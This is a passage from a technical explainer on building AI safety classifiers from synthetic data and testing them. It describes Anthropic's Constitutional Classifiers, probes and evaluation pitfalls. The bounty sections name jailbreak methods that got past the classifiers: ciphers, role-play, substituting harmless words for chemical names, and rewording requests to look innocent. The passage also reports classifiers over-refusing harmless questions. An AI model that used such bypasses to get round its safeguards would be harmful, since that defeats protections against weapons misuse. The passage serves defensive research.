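Sharma and colleagues also added a fixed pool of harmless queries and replies, which they collected from contractors instead of Claude's users. These show the classifier what ordinary conversations look like, but few come as close to the subject of chemical weapons as the examples generated from the harmless rules.

To measure the effect of the harmless rules, the team trained classifiers with and without the examples written from them, keeping the contractors' pool in both cases. Including the examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. The threshold explains why harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks.

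Suppose 2% of a service's harmless messages are chemistry questions, and the builder accepts one false alarm per 1,000 harmless messages. Even if every false alarm is a chemistry question, the classifier can flag at most 5% of harmless chemistry questions. A classifier that was trained on chemistry mostly in attacks will give many of these questions high scores, so the builder has to raise the threshold until at least 95% of harmless chemistry questions pass. Attacks that read like ordinary chemistry questions then pass too. If the classifier has learned to give harmless chemistry low scores, the builder can set a much lower threshold and catch more attacks with the same number of false alarms.

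Removing any one of the three groups of rules about harmless content also made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. No single group mattered most for both classifiers. In early experiments, the team reduced false alarms further by finding harmless subjects that the classifier wrongly blocked, adding rules for them, and retraining.

The last step is to set the thresholds on text that did not come from the generator. Sharma and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts within three limits:

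- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives on longer WildChat conversations than without the classifiers
- at most 5% false positives on single WildChat queries
- at most 5 percentage points more false positives on OR-Bench than without the classifiers.

A classifier with an acceptable average error rate can still make many errors in the subject it is meant to guard. Claude by itself refused 3.6% of chemistry conversations from WildChat, and the finished classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the errors come partly from a limited understanding of chemistry.

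### What the first tests showed

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems in different ways.

| | Prototype | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Refusals on real Claude traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Test | Over 3,000 hours of attacks by people | Generated jailbreak attempts |
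| Result | No universal jailbreak found | Over 95% blocked, compared with 14% without classifiers |

The team invited 405 people to a bounty programme for the prototype, and about 183 actively participated. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers. Under a stricter standard that required detail similar to that model's, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all of their reports. The successful attacks mostly reworded harmful questions to look innocent, or produced very long answers that scored well partly because of their length.

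This is weaker evidence for the training data than the number of hours suggests, because a system that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic will resist many attacks just by blocking so much. The team later used their improved method to build new classifiers for the prototype's subject and tested them on a sample of the participants' prompts. The new classifiers let through fewer attacks than the prototype while refusing only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. But the participants had designed those prompts to beat the prototype, and people attacking the new version could have adapted to it.

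The team tested the improved chemical-weapons system with generated attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, rather than through that red teaming. They built the attempts by combining published jailbreaks, tricks their own testers had found, and text transformations such as ciphers and translation, then kept only those that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They held out 5,681 attempts that used only jailbreaks and transformations absent from the training data. Some of these jailbreaks were entirely new, and others were designed to get past classifiers.

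The result is good evidence that the classifiers can recognise known subjects in unfamiliar forms. It provides little evidence about unfamiliar subjects, because all ten questions fell within the written rules. The team also appears to have used the jailbreak attempts to choose the two thresholds, though adjusting only two numbers is unlikely to have raised the score much.

The 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to about 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the same research, the rise was not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%.

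Sharma and colleagues found that more training data made the classifiers substantially more robust, and using more kinds of transformation generally did too. Larger classifiers also did better, and for input classifiers the gap between familiar and held-out attacks narrowed. Output classifiers did better on held-out attacks than on familiar ones. The transformations changed the users' requests, so the replies may still have been familiar to the output classifier. The held-out attacks also tended to make Claude's replies less coherent, which may have made the replies look more suspicious.

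In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system designed to block questions about chemical weapons for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. The training method had included examples of coded messages and known jailbreak styles, so training on a type of attack does not guarantee that the classifier will catch it.

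The test was harder on the classifiers than real use in some ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader which answers were good enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week.

### Giving the classifier more context

Testers found kinds of attack that the first design missed, and the main remedy was to give the classifier more context, not only more training data. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads Claude's reply together with the messages that led to it. They used the same kind of synthetic data as before and found that an ordinary input classifier could do the new job without special training. Like adding a card's 24-hour total to the toy fraud detector, this change gave the classifier information that more examples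 could not supply.

Later versions of the system use less compute. In a two-stage version, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The production version replaces the small classifier with an activation probe, which uses the numbers Claude computes internally as it processes a conversation.

The table shows how each design did against people paid to find jailbreaks. A serious failure is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

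| Design | Serious failures | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier failed about half as often per query as the old design, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally strong, the exchange classifier would average about 3.7 of the 15 failures, and would have two or fewer about one time in four by chance.

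The three later designs read both sides of the conversation, and together they failed 8 times in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old design, chance would produce a difference this large in their favour only about one time in 20. This is better evidence, although the guarded models, questions and rewards changed between tests. Many queries also came from the same people refining the same attack, so the queries are not independent.

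Cunningham and colleagues estimate that participants spent 1,736 hours attacking the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. Bounty participants also found no universal jailbreak that extracted fully detailed answers from the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak therefore does not show that none exists.

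The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, beginning in December 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% published for the original system in early 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design, their version refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The final design's rate is about a third lower than that, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The clearest improvement is that the final design uses less compute.

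In the earlier example of a service with 100 attacks among 10 million conversations, a 0.05% flag rate would mean flagging about 5,000 conversations, and at most 2% of those could be attacks.

### Training a probe on whole-conversation labels

The probe learns from the same synthetic conversations as the other classifiers, but it has to give a score after every token (a word or piece of a word). The labels apply only to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and one later turns into a request for a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, because half of the conversations that begin this way are labelled harmful.

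Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm. They average the probe's raw score over the last 16 tokens and call the result *z*. With the settings they used, the weight of position *t* in the training penalty is

weight at *t* = exp(*z* at *t*) / sum of exp(*z*) over all positions.

In a conversation with three positions scored −4, −4 and 4, the third receives more than 99.9% of the weight. If the conversation is harmful, training raises the third score and barely changes the scores of the harmless opening. Nearly all the penalty for a harmless conversation also falls on the highest score, so training reduces the brief spikes that would cause false alarms.

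The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers whose attempts were not in the training data. It caught almost as many attacks as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The two tended to miss different attacks, so combining their scores worked better than either alone. In the production version, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which averages the two scores with nearly equal weights.

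The probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the synthetic data. This differs from the 2025 finding that larger classifiers kept improving with more data, perhaps because a probe is a simple model. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a team relying only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases, so they recommend regular red teaming by people.

### Deployed systems in 2026

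Anthropic still uses written rules to generate training data for its newest models. The classifier launched with Claude Fable 5 drew its boundary too broadly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" was enough to send a user to a less capable model. Anthropic deliberately chose a broad classifier so it could release the model while it worked on a more precise one.

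Anthropic began the August 2026 update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, by rewriting the constitution's rules to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The company checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a miss rate. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from separating harmful from harmless requests more accurately and how much from allowing more requests of every kind.

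Anthropic trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers on four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. A hired tester and a criminal can send the same request, so the correct label depends on who is asking and whether they have permission. A language model can write the request but cannot determine its label from the text, and better policy wording may not solve this problem.

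For now, Anthropic aims to block the whole high-risk category. It also blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin, which is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic responded to a reported bypass by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes another approach, which is to check who the users are, since the text alone doesn't show this. Approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable without Fable's strong cyber and biology safeguards.

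A well-trained classifier also has to work correctly in deployment. During the prototype's bounty programme, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports a much larger gap in protection, which lasted 11 months. Neither problem came from the training data, and testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed either one.

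The most direct evidence that Anthropic's other safeguards missed real misuse comes from *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026). Zhang, Xia and colleagues ask Claude to assess the safety of its conversation after each reply. Since June 2026, Anthropic has used these assessments to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified, and to improve its other classifiers. On Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% figure measures agreement with another AI system, so it does not account for attacks that both systems miss.

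## Choosing a text generator and checking its output

A written policy specifies which subjects the synthetic examples cover, but the builder still has to get a model to write them. Some builders ask a model for harmful text, while others train a model on a classifier's mistakes. The methods need different amounts of real data, and each can produce text that teaches the classifier the wrong thing.

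### Prompting a model

The simplest method is to prompt a language model with a description of the text you want. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Apple does this for unsafe requests. Experts write a few examples of each type of harm. A language model then lists related concepts, puts them in sentences a user might type, and varies the tone and wording.

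Adding more synthetic text did not always improve results. The team had models paraphrase existing prompts and write new ones, then added these to a small classifier's training data. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real conversations with a chatbot, adding 100,000 prompts raised PR-AUC from 0.442 to 0.666, but adding a million raised it only to 0.565. On the WildGuard benchmark, no amount of added text raised PR-AUC above the original 0.899.

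Prompting also fails if the model refuses. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, used a commercial GPT-5 service to write training prompts for a Polish classifier, but the service's content filter blocked about 90% of their requests for self-harm examples. They instead used a program that combined verbs, targets and contexts from lists. The Apple team used models without safety training to write its unsafe prompts, and Anthropic similarly used a helpful-only model.

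### Steering a model's activations

Activation steering changes a model's internal numbers as it writes, rather than changing its instructions. Deshpande and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on steered text are better than those trained on prompted text. They studied four faults in chatbot replies: toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination (inventing facts) and unfaithfulness (making claims that a supplied document does not support).

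The basic method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), starts with 128 pairs of texts, one showing the fault and one without it. The researcher records the model's activations at the end of each text and averages the differences within pairs. The result is a steering vector, *v*. As the model writes each new token, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector:

new activations = old activations + *λv*

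A larger *λ* steers more strongly. The second method rescales *v* to length one, so that *λ* alone sets the strength. The third fits a logistic regression that separates the two groups of activations and uses its weights as the vector. The fourth uses a recursive feature machine, a more flexible learner that finds the directions in the activations that best separate the groups.

Deshpande and colleagues compared two sizes of the OLMo-2 model, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, at ten steering strengths. Stronger steering made the fault more common but the text less coherent. It also made the set of replies less diverse in 7 of the 8 combinations of model and fault. The smaller model balanced these qualities significantly better in 8 of 16 comparisons and the larger one in 2, so they used the smaller one to produce training data.

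They then replaced all the faulty replies in each training set with generated ones, kept the original good replies, and trained a classifier based on Mistral-7B. The table shows its ROC-AUC on the original test data. The last column gives the best of 28 steering runs for each fault (four methods at seven strengths each).

| Fault | Original data | Prompted text | Best steered text |
|---|---|---|---|
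| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

Steering beat prompting on three of the four faults but never matched the original data. It closed about half the gap between prompting and the original data on unfaithfulness, and about a fifth on sycophancy. Only 41 of 136 steering configurations beat prompting, including 12 of 24 extra runs that steered a single layer instead of all of them.

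Even the three-out-of-four result makes steering look better than it is, because it compares the best of 28 steering runs, chosen by test score, with a single prompting run. A builder would have to choose a run using validation data. The steering runs with the highest validation scores still beat prompting on sycophancy and unfaithfulness, but scored just below it on hallucination, at 0.988.

In the experiment, every faulty training reply came from the generator and every good one from the original dataset, so the classifier could have learned to recognise generated text rather than faults, as intrusion detectors learned to recognise their test network. This may explain part of the gap between generated and original data, for both prompting and steering.

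To choose a steering strength without training a classifier each time, Deshpande and colleagues recommend rescaling success (how clearly the text shows the fault), coherence and diversity to run from 0 to 1, then taking their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/success + 1/coherence + 1/diversity)

A low value on any one measure lowers the harmonic mean more than it lowers the ordinary average. A setting with values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 has a harmonic mean of 0.23 and an ordinary average of 0.53, while a setting with 0.6 on all three measures has 0.6 for both.

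The rule is better than maximising success, which was associated with worse classifiers on both sycophancy and unfaithfulness. But the evidence for the rule is uneven. On unfaithfulness, the correlation between the score and the classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.62 to 0.65 in the single-layer runs but at most 0.27 across the 28 runs, which could easily be due to chance.

Steering also needs labelled examples. The study used 456 texts per fault, including the validation data, and half of them were faulty. A builder who already has that many may gain little from steering, because when Deshpande and colleagues added steered text to the original faulty replies instead of replacing them, the classifier scored about the same as with the original data alone, even with poor steering settings.

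### Rewriting known examples

*GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) generates variations of existing harmful prompts in two stages. The researchers developed the method at the bank Capital One for cases where a safety team has written only a small set of examples of a new threat.

The geometric stage represents each prompt as a single vector, the sum of the vectors that a language model uses for the prompt's tokens. Rad and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write a prompt from this vector and the name of the harm category, with a penalty for straying from the vector. Because the sum does not record word order, the model cannot reliably copy the original prompt and writes a similar one instead.

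In the revision stage, another language model rewrites the prompts according to instructions, and each rewrite has to pass three checks:

- An embedding model, which converts text to numbers that reflect its meaning, confirms that the rewrite is not too similar to the original.
- An evaluating language model confirms that it still belongs to the same category.
- The evaluating model also confirms that it follows at least one of the instructions.

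If a rewrite fails, the evaluating model outputs the reason and the first model generates another rewrite. Most rewrites that passed did so in the first round.

The experiments began with 600 examples per category, then added 600 in the geometric stage and 1,200 in the revision stage. The table shows the F1 scores of two classifiers on two benchmarks, averaged over the categories.

| Training data | BeaverTails, ModernBERT | BeaverTails, RoBERTa | WildGuard, ModernBERT | WildGuard, RoBERTa |
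|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Geometric stage added | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Both stages added | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Both stages added, rewrites unchecked | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most useful result for someone building a classifier. With ModernBERT on BeaverTails, adding unchecked rewrites made the classifier worse than adding none.

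The size of the overall gain is harder to interpret because Rad and colleagues did not test simpler ways of enlarging the training set, such as copying examples or paraphrasing them without the geometric stage. Ilin and colleagues list WildGuard among synthetically generated datasets, so it is also a weak stand-in for real attacks. GRAID derives every new prompt from an existing one and keeps its category, so it can vary the form of a known attack but is unlikely to produce a family of attacks missing from the original data.

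### Searching for the classifier's mistakes

The Apple team also tried to generate the examples that its classifier found hardest. Ilin and colleagues describe five steps.

1. Train a small classifier, with 300 million parameters, and calculate its loss on every training example.
2. Discard the 20% of examples with the highest loss, which are likely to be mislabelled or abnormal.
3. Keep the remaining examples whose loss is above average, as "hard but learnable".
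4. Fine-tune a larger language model on them and have it write 10,000 new examples.
5. Train the classifier further on the new examples.

A more aggressive version trained the generator by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's loss as the reward. The generator learned to write unsafe text when asked for safe text and the reverse, so the classifier trained on the wrong labels. This happened because each example was labeled according to what the generator had been asked for, and the loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to that label. Suppose the classifier gives an obviously harmful request a 99% probability of being harmful. If the generator had been asked for a harmful request, its reward is −ln(0.99), or 0.01. If it had been asked for a safe request, its reward for the same text is −ln(0.01), or 4.6.

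The table shows the classifier's scores on ToxicChat.

| Training data | F1 | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned original data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Examples from the fine-tuned generator added | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Generator also rewarded for loss | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Reward training repeated | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning the generator on hard examples improved the classifier's ranking of prompts, raising its PR-AUC. F1 fell, probably because the old threshold no longer suited the new scores. Rewarding the generator for the classifier's loss improved neither measure, and repeating it lowered both. An obvious remedy is to give the reward only when an independent model confirms the label, but Ilin and colleagues did not report testing this.

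### Checks before training

A builder can catch many of these faults by inspecting the text before training on it.

The builder should check the labels first. Ilin and colleagues ask several language models to judge each example and discard it if the majority confidently disagrees with its label. Discarding examples with a high loss, as in their search for hard examples, takes less computation, but it can also remove correctly labelled attacks from unfamiliar families, because these have a high loss too. This is a serious drawback when attacks are rare, so the builder should read a sample of the discarded examples before deleting them.

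Diversity has to be measured across the whole set, because a thousand well-written prompts can all be versions of one idea. Deshpande and colleagues compressed each set of texts like a computer file, since repetitive text shrinks more. They also measured how many of the four-word sequences in each set were distinct. Both measures depend on text length, so the researchers first cut the texts to a common length.

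Length and style matter most when they differ between harmful and harmless examples. GRAID's accepted rewrites of BeaverTails averaged 26 words per sentence, up from 14 in the originals, and their reading level rose from about third grade to ninth. If a builder generated only the harmful examples this way, the classifier could learn to treat long sentences as a sign of harm. Generating the harmless examples with the same model and instructions removes much of this risk.

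A builder can also keep only the synthetic examples that resemble real ones. Ilin and colleagues compared embeddings and discarded synthetic examples whose similarity to real validation examples was below 0.60. On ToxicChat, F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.77 and PR-AUC from 0.56 to 0.79. They don't say whether they scored the classifier on the same validation examples, which would exaggerate the gain. The filter can also reduce coverage, because it may discard synthetic attacks from families missing from the builder's real examples.

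Near-duplicates within the training set waste effort, but duplicates shared with the test set invalidate the test results. Górski and colleagues compared their training data with six public benchmarks, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing. The training data contained 899 of the 900 examples in one benchmark, PL-Guard, so their classifier's F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe text on that benchmark reflected memorisation. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so they recommend also looking for shared word sequences and similar embeddings.

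The last check is to train a simple model, such as a logistic regression on word counts, to tell synthetic harmful examples from real ones. A ROC-AUC near 0.5 on held-out text means the model found no obvious difference. If the score is near 1, the model's most heavily weighted words show what to fix, such as a stock opening phrase. A high score is less worrying if the harmless examples come from the same generator and contain the same phrase, because the phrase then doesn't help predict the label. A builder who has no real attacks can run the check only on harmless examples, which at least shows what patterns the generator tends to repeat.

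### Matching a benchmark's style

Matching style seemed to bring large gains for Baszta, the Polish classifier, which sorts text into five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Górski and colleagues tested it on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 prompts that mostly command a chatbot to do something harmful, with openings such as "Devise a strategy". Most of their training text was statements, so they generated 812 prompts phrased as commands. In a controlled test, removing all the synthetic data lowered the average F1 over the five categories from 0.633 to 0.472.

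Adding 340 synthetic crime prompts reportedly raised the F1 for crime from 0.675 to 0.985. A classifier that flags every prompt would get the same score, because the benchmark labels 505 of its 520 prompts as crime. It would have 505 true positives, 15 false positives and no misses, for an F1 of 2 × 505 / (2 × 505 + 15) = 0.985. The earlier model could have reached this score with a low enough threshold, so the gain is not evidence that the synthetic prompts made the classifier better at distinguishing crime from other prompts.

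When Górski and colleagues tuned the final classifier's thresholds on part of Gadzi Język, the classifier flagged crime in every safe text they tried. Tuning on balanced data cut the false positive rate to 5.5%, but the average F1 on Gadzi Język was then only 0.496, compared with 0.462 for a logistic regression on words and short character sequences.

Style matching can amount to fitting the test, depending on where the style comes from. People do give chatbots commands, so a builder could use a chatbot's own traffic to justify writing examples as commands. But Górski and colleagues took the style from the benchmark, chose their best model by its score there, and reported that score. They acknowledge a "soft adaptation to the test distribution". The benchmark's prompts also come from a collection that researchers assembled, so matching them brings the training data closer to what researchers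 expect attackers to write.

A fairer test uses prompts from another source, such as the Polish part of the PolyGuardPrompts benchmark. There, Baszta's F1 was 0.570 on plain prompts and 0.551 on prompts disguised as role-play or fiction, while the F1 of Sójka, an earlier Polish classifier, fell from 0.512 to 0.425. The synthetic commands may have made Baszta more robust to disguise, although the difference between the two drops was only marginally significant. Baszta was still not a strong classifier overall. On the whole benchmark, it scored 0.562 and flagged 36% of harmless prompts, while a third Polish model of the same size scored 0.816 and flagged 7%.

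### Probes trained only on synthetic text

The most favourable result comes from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained activation probes, like the one in Anthropic's production system, to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. All the training text was synthetic, but the best probes averaged a ROC-AUC above 0.91 on six datasets not used in training.

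The way McKenzie and colleagues generated the text probably helped. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and type of user. It then wrote a message for each situation, with instructions to make the two messages as similar as possible. Both classes therefore shared a generator, subjects, languages and tones. The researchers removed ambiguous messages and those that a word-count classifier could label too easily, which left about 8,000.

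Five of the six test sets consist of text that McKenzie and colleagues class as natural, including medical notes, messages about mental health and prompts from red-teaming exercises. The probes therefore did more than recognise GPT-4o's writing style. But a high-stakes conversation isn't necessarily an attack, since it may be a patient describing a dangerous symptom, and red-teamers are paid or invited to imitate attackers. The result shows that synthetic text can teach a broad concept that applies to human writing, but leaves open whether it can teach a classifier to catch people who are trying to hide their purpose.

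The tests were also easier than deployment. McKenzie and colleagues discarded test examples that GPT-4o found ambiguous, which removed the hardest cases, and balanced each set so that half the examples were high-stakes. GPT-4o wrote the training data and labelled the test sets, so a probe scored well by agreeing with GPT-4o. The labels are still reasonable, because people agreed with them 86.7% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other (77.6%), according to a separate summary by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues.

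The average ROC-AUC does not show some weak results. The probes did worse than nearly all the alternatives on the mental-health messages, and the researchers could not identify why. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among 10 million conversations, a probe with those rates would catch 43 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Single words could also cause false positives, as when the probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an "emergency exit".

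McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 real, labelled examples from the target dataset raised the probes' average ROC-AUC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. Even with 256 real examples, probes also trained on the synthetic text did better than probes trained on the real examples alone. This is good evidence for using both, at least when the real examples come from the traffic the classifier will monitor.

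### Prompting a general model instead

A builder could also skip training and ask a general language model whether each conversation is harmful. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations their probes read. They report its average ROC-AUC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, both higher than the 0.916 of a probe trained only on synthetic text. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best prompted or fine-tuned language model caught 55% of high-stakes cases, compared with 43% for the probe.

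Prompting still took some labelled data, because the researchers used development examples to choose among four prompt wordings for each model. The wording made a large difference, especially for small models. Reasoning step by step before answering helped some models and hurt others. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the two smallest models, gave an invalid answer 77% of the time when it reasoned this way. The test may also favour general models, because a general model produced the labels.

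The main reason to train a classifier is to save compute. Llama-3.3-70B needs about 140 billion operations to process each token, while the probe needs about 16,000 if the chatbot has already computed the activations. The probe also works well alongside a larger model. Sending a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model only the 40% of conversations the probe was least certain about gave the same ROC-AUC as running that model on all of them.

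A general model that labels well enough to supervise a classifier could also monitor for attacks itself, so it is a baseline that the classifier has to match at lower cost. Prompting the general model directly also avoids the artefacts of generated training text, but it may still have blind spots. If it cannot recognise a new kind of attack, it will miss that attack when used as a monitor. When used to check labels, it may discard the synthetic examples that would have trained a classifier to catch the attack.

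## Testing for blind spots before deployment

The usual way to test a classifier is to hold back a random part of the data and train on the rest. When the attacks are synthetic, both parts come from the same generator, so the test measures how well the classifier has learned what that generator produces. A classifier can score well on this test and still miss attack families that the generator never produces.

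### How the mix of families changes recall

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of attacks in family A, 90% in family B and 5% in family C. The builder's generator produces A and B in equal numbers and never produces C. Overall recall is the average of the three figures, weighted by each family's share of the attacks:

recall = 0.95 × share of A + 0.90 × share of B + 0.05 × share of C

| Attacks | A | B | C | Recall |
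|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test | 50% | 50% | 0% | 92.5% |
| One possible real mix | 70% | 20% | 10% | 85% |
| Another possible real mix | 30% | 10% | 60% | 40.5% |

The classifier is the same in every row. With the first real mix, recall is 7.5 points below the test result, a gap that a builder might attribute to chance. With the second, the classifier misses most attacks. Attackers choose the mix, and if they find that A and B no longer work, they have a reason to switch to C.

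A builder who reports recall separately for each attack family can recalculate overall recall for any mix of attacks. The lowest figure also shows which family attackers are likely to turn to. Per-family recall doesn't help with attack families that nobody has listed.

### What a test without misses proves

Suppose the classifier catches all *n* attacks in a test. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of such a result is (1 − *m*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

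(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At 95% confidence, a classifier that catches all of 50 test attacks could still miss up to about 6% of attacks (3/50), and one that catches all of 300 could miss up to 1% (3/300).

The rule assumes that the test attacks are independent. If a builder makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 requests 100 times each, the test may be little more informative than one with 30 independent attacks, for which the limit is 10%.

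The rule also applies only to the distribution the test attacks came from. If the classifier caught all 3,000 independent attacks from A and B, its miss rate on that mix would probably be below 0.1%. It could still miss every attack from C, because the test sampled only from A and B.

A small random sample of real attacks would be more informative. If C makes up 10% of real attacks, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one from C. Drawing such a sample is hard because builders mostly know about attacks that some detector or victim noticed. Reviewing random traffic avoids this bias, but in the earlier example of 100 attacks among 10 million conversations, reviewers would have to read about 3 million conversations to find 30 attacks, even if they recognised every attack they read. Most builders instead use tests that differ from the training data in ways they can control,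 starting with the easiest.

### Splitting before resampling

At a minimum, a test set must contain no near-copies of training examples. Oversampling the whole dataset with SMOTE before splitting it breaks this rule in two ways. The training set may contain synthetic points very close to real attacks in the test set, and the test set may contain synthetic points close to real attacks that the classifier trained on.

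Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, measured the effect of applying SMOTE before splitting data into training and test sets. They generated 10,000 points with five random features and labelled 10% of them positive at random, so there was nothing to learn. A classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 0.95 with SMOTE before the split, but only 0.48 with SMOTE after the split and 0.49 without SMOTE, which is no better than guessing.

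Vandewiele and colleagues examined research on predicting premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. The public dataset for this has 300 recordings, 38 of them from women who gave birth early. They found 24 machine-learning studies that used it, and suspected that 11 had oversampled before splitting the data into training and test sets. They rebuilt all 11 methods and could approach the published scores only by making the same mistake. Seven of the studies had reported ROC-AUCs between 0.89 and 0.99. When Vandewiele and colleagues oversampled after the split, the 11 methods scored between 0.47 and 0.62.

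Resampling before splitting the data is a common mistake. Intharah and colleagues examined the full text of 110 randomly drawn papers that apply SMOTE or similar methods, and found that 46 had resampled first. After weighting by publication period, they estimate that 37% of applications do so, with a 95% interval from 26% to 48%. Another 23 papers did not report the order. Intharah and colleagues also found eight studies that compared the two orders directly, and resampling first inflated the results in all eight.

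*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) shows that extra positives in a test set can sometimes be detected from the published scores, without rerunning the experiment. For example, in a single round of testing on 38 positive recordings, a classifier that misses one has a recall of 97.4%, and the only higher score possible is 100%. A reported recall of 99% would suggest that the test set contained more than 38 positives.

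Generated text can leak in the same way. If a model paraphrases one harmful request 20 times and a random split puts some of the paraphrases in the training set and others in the test set, the classifier can pass the test by memorizing the request. A builder can prevent this by splitting the original requests first and generating variants separately for each set, so every translation or rewording stays with its original.

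### Holding out a source

Even without duplicates, a classifier can learn patterns specific to one dataset, as did the intrusion detectors that failed outside their own test network. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) looked for the same problem in classifiers of malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model, often placed inside an email or document it reads.

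Fomin trained simple activation probes on four language models and tested them in two ways. The first shuffled all the datasets together before splitting them into training and test sets. The second held out one dataset at a time for testing and trained on the others. The table shows the ROC-AUCs.

| Model | Shuffled data | Unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
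| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Part of the gap may arise because Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained probes (two of the datasets counted as one). If some probes generally give higher scores than others, the pooled figure falls even when each probe ranks its own prompts well.

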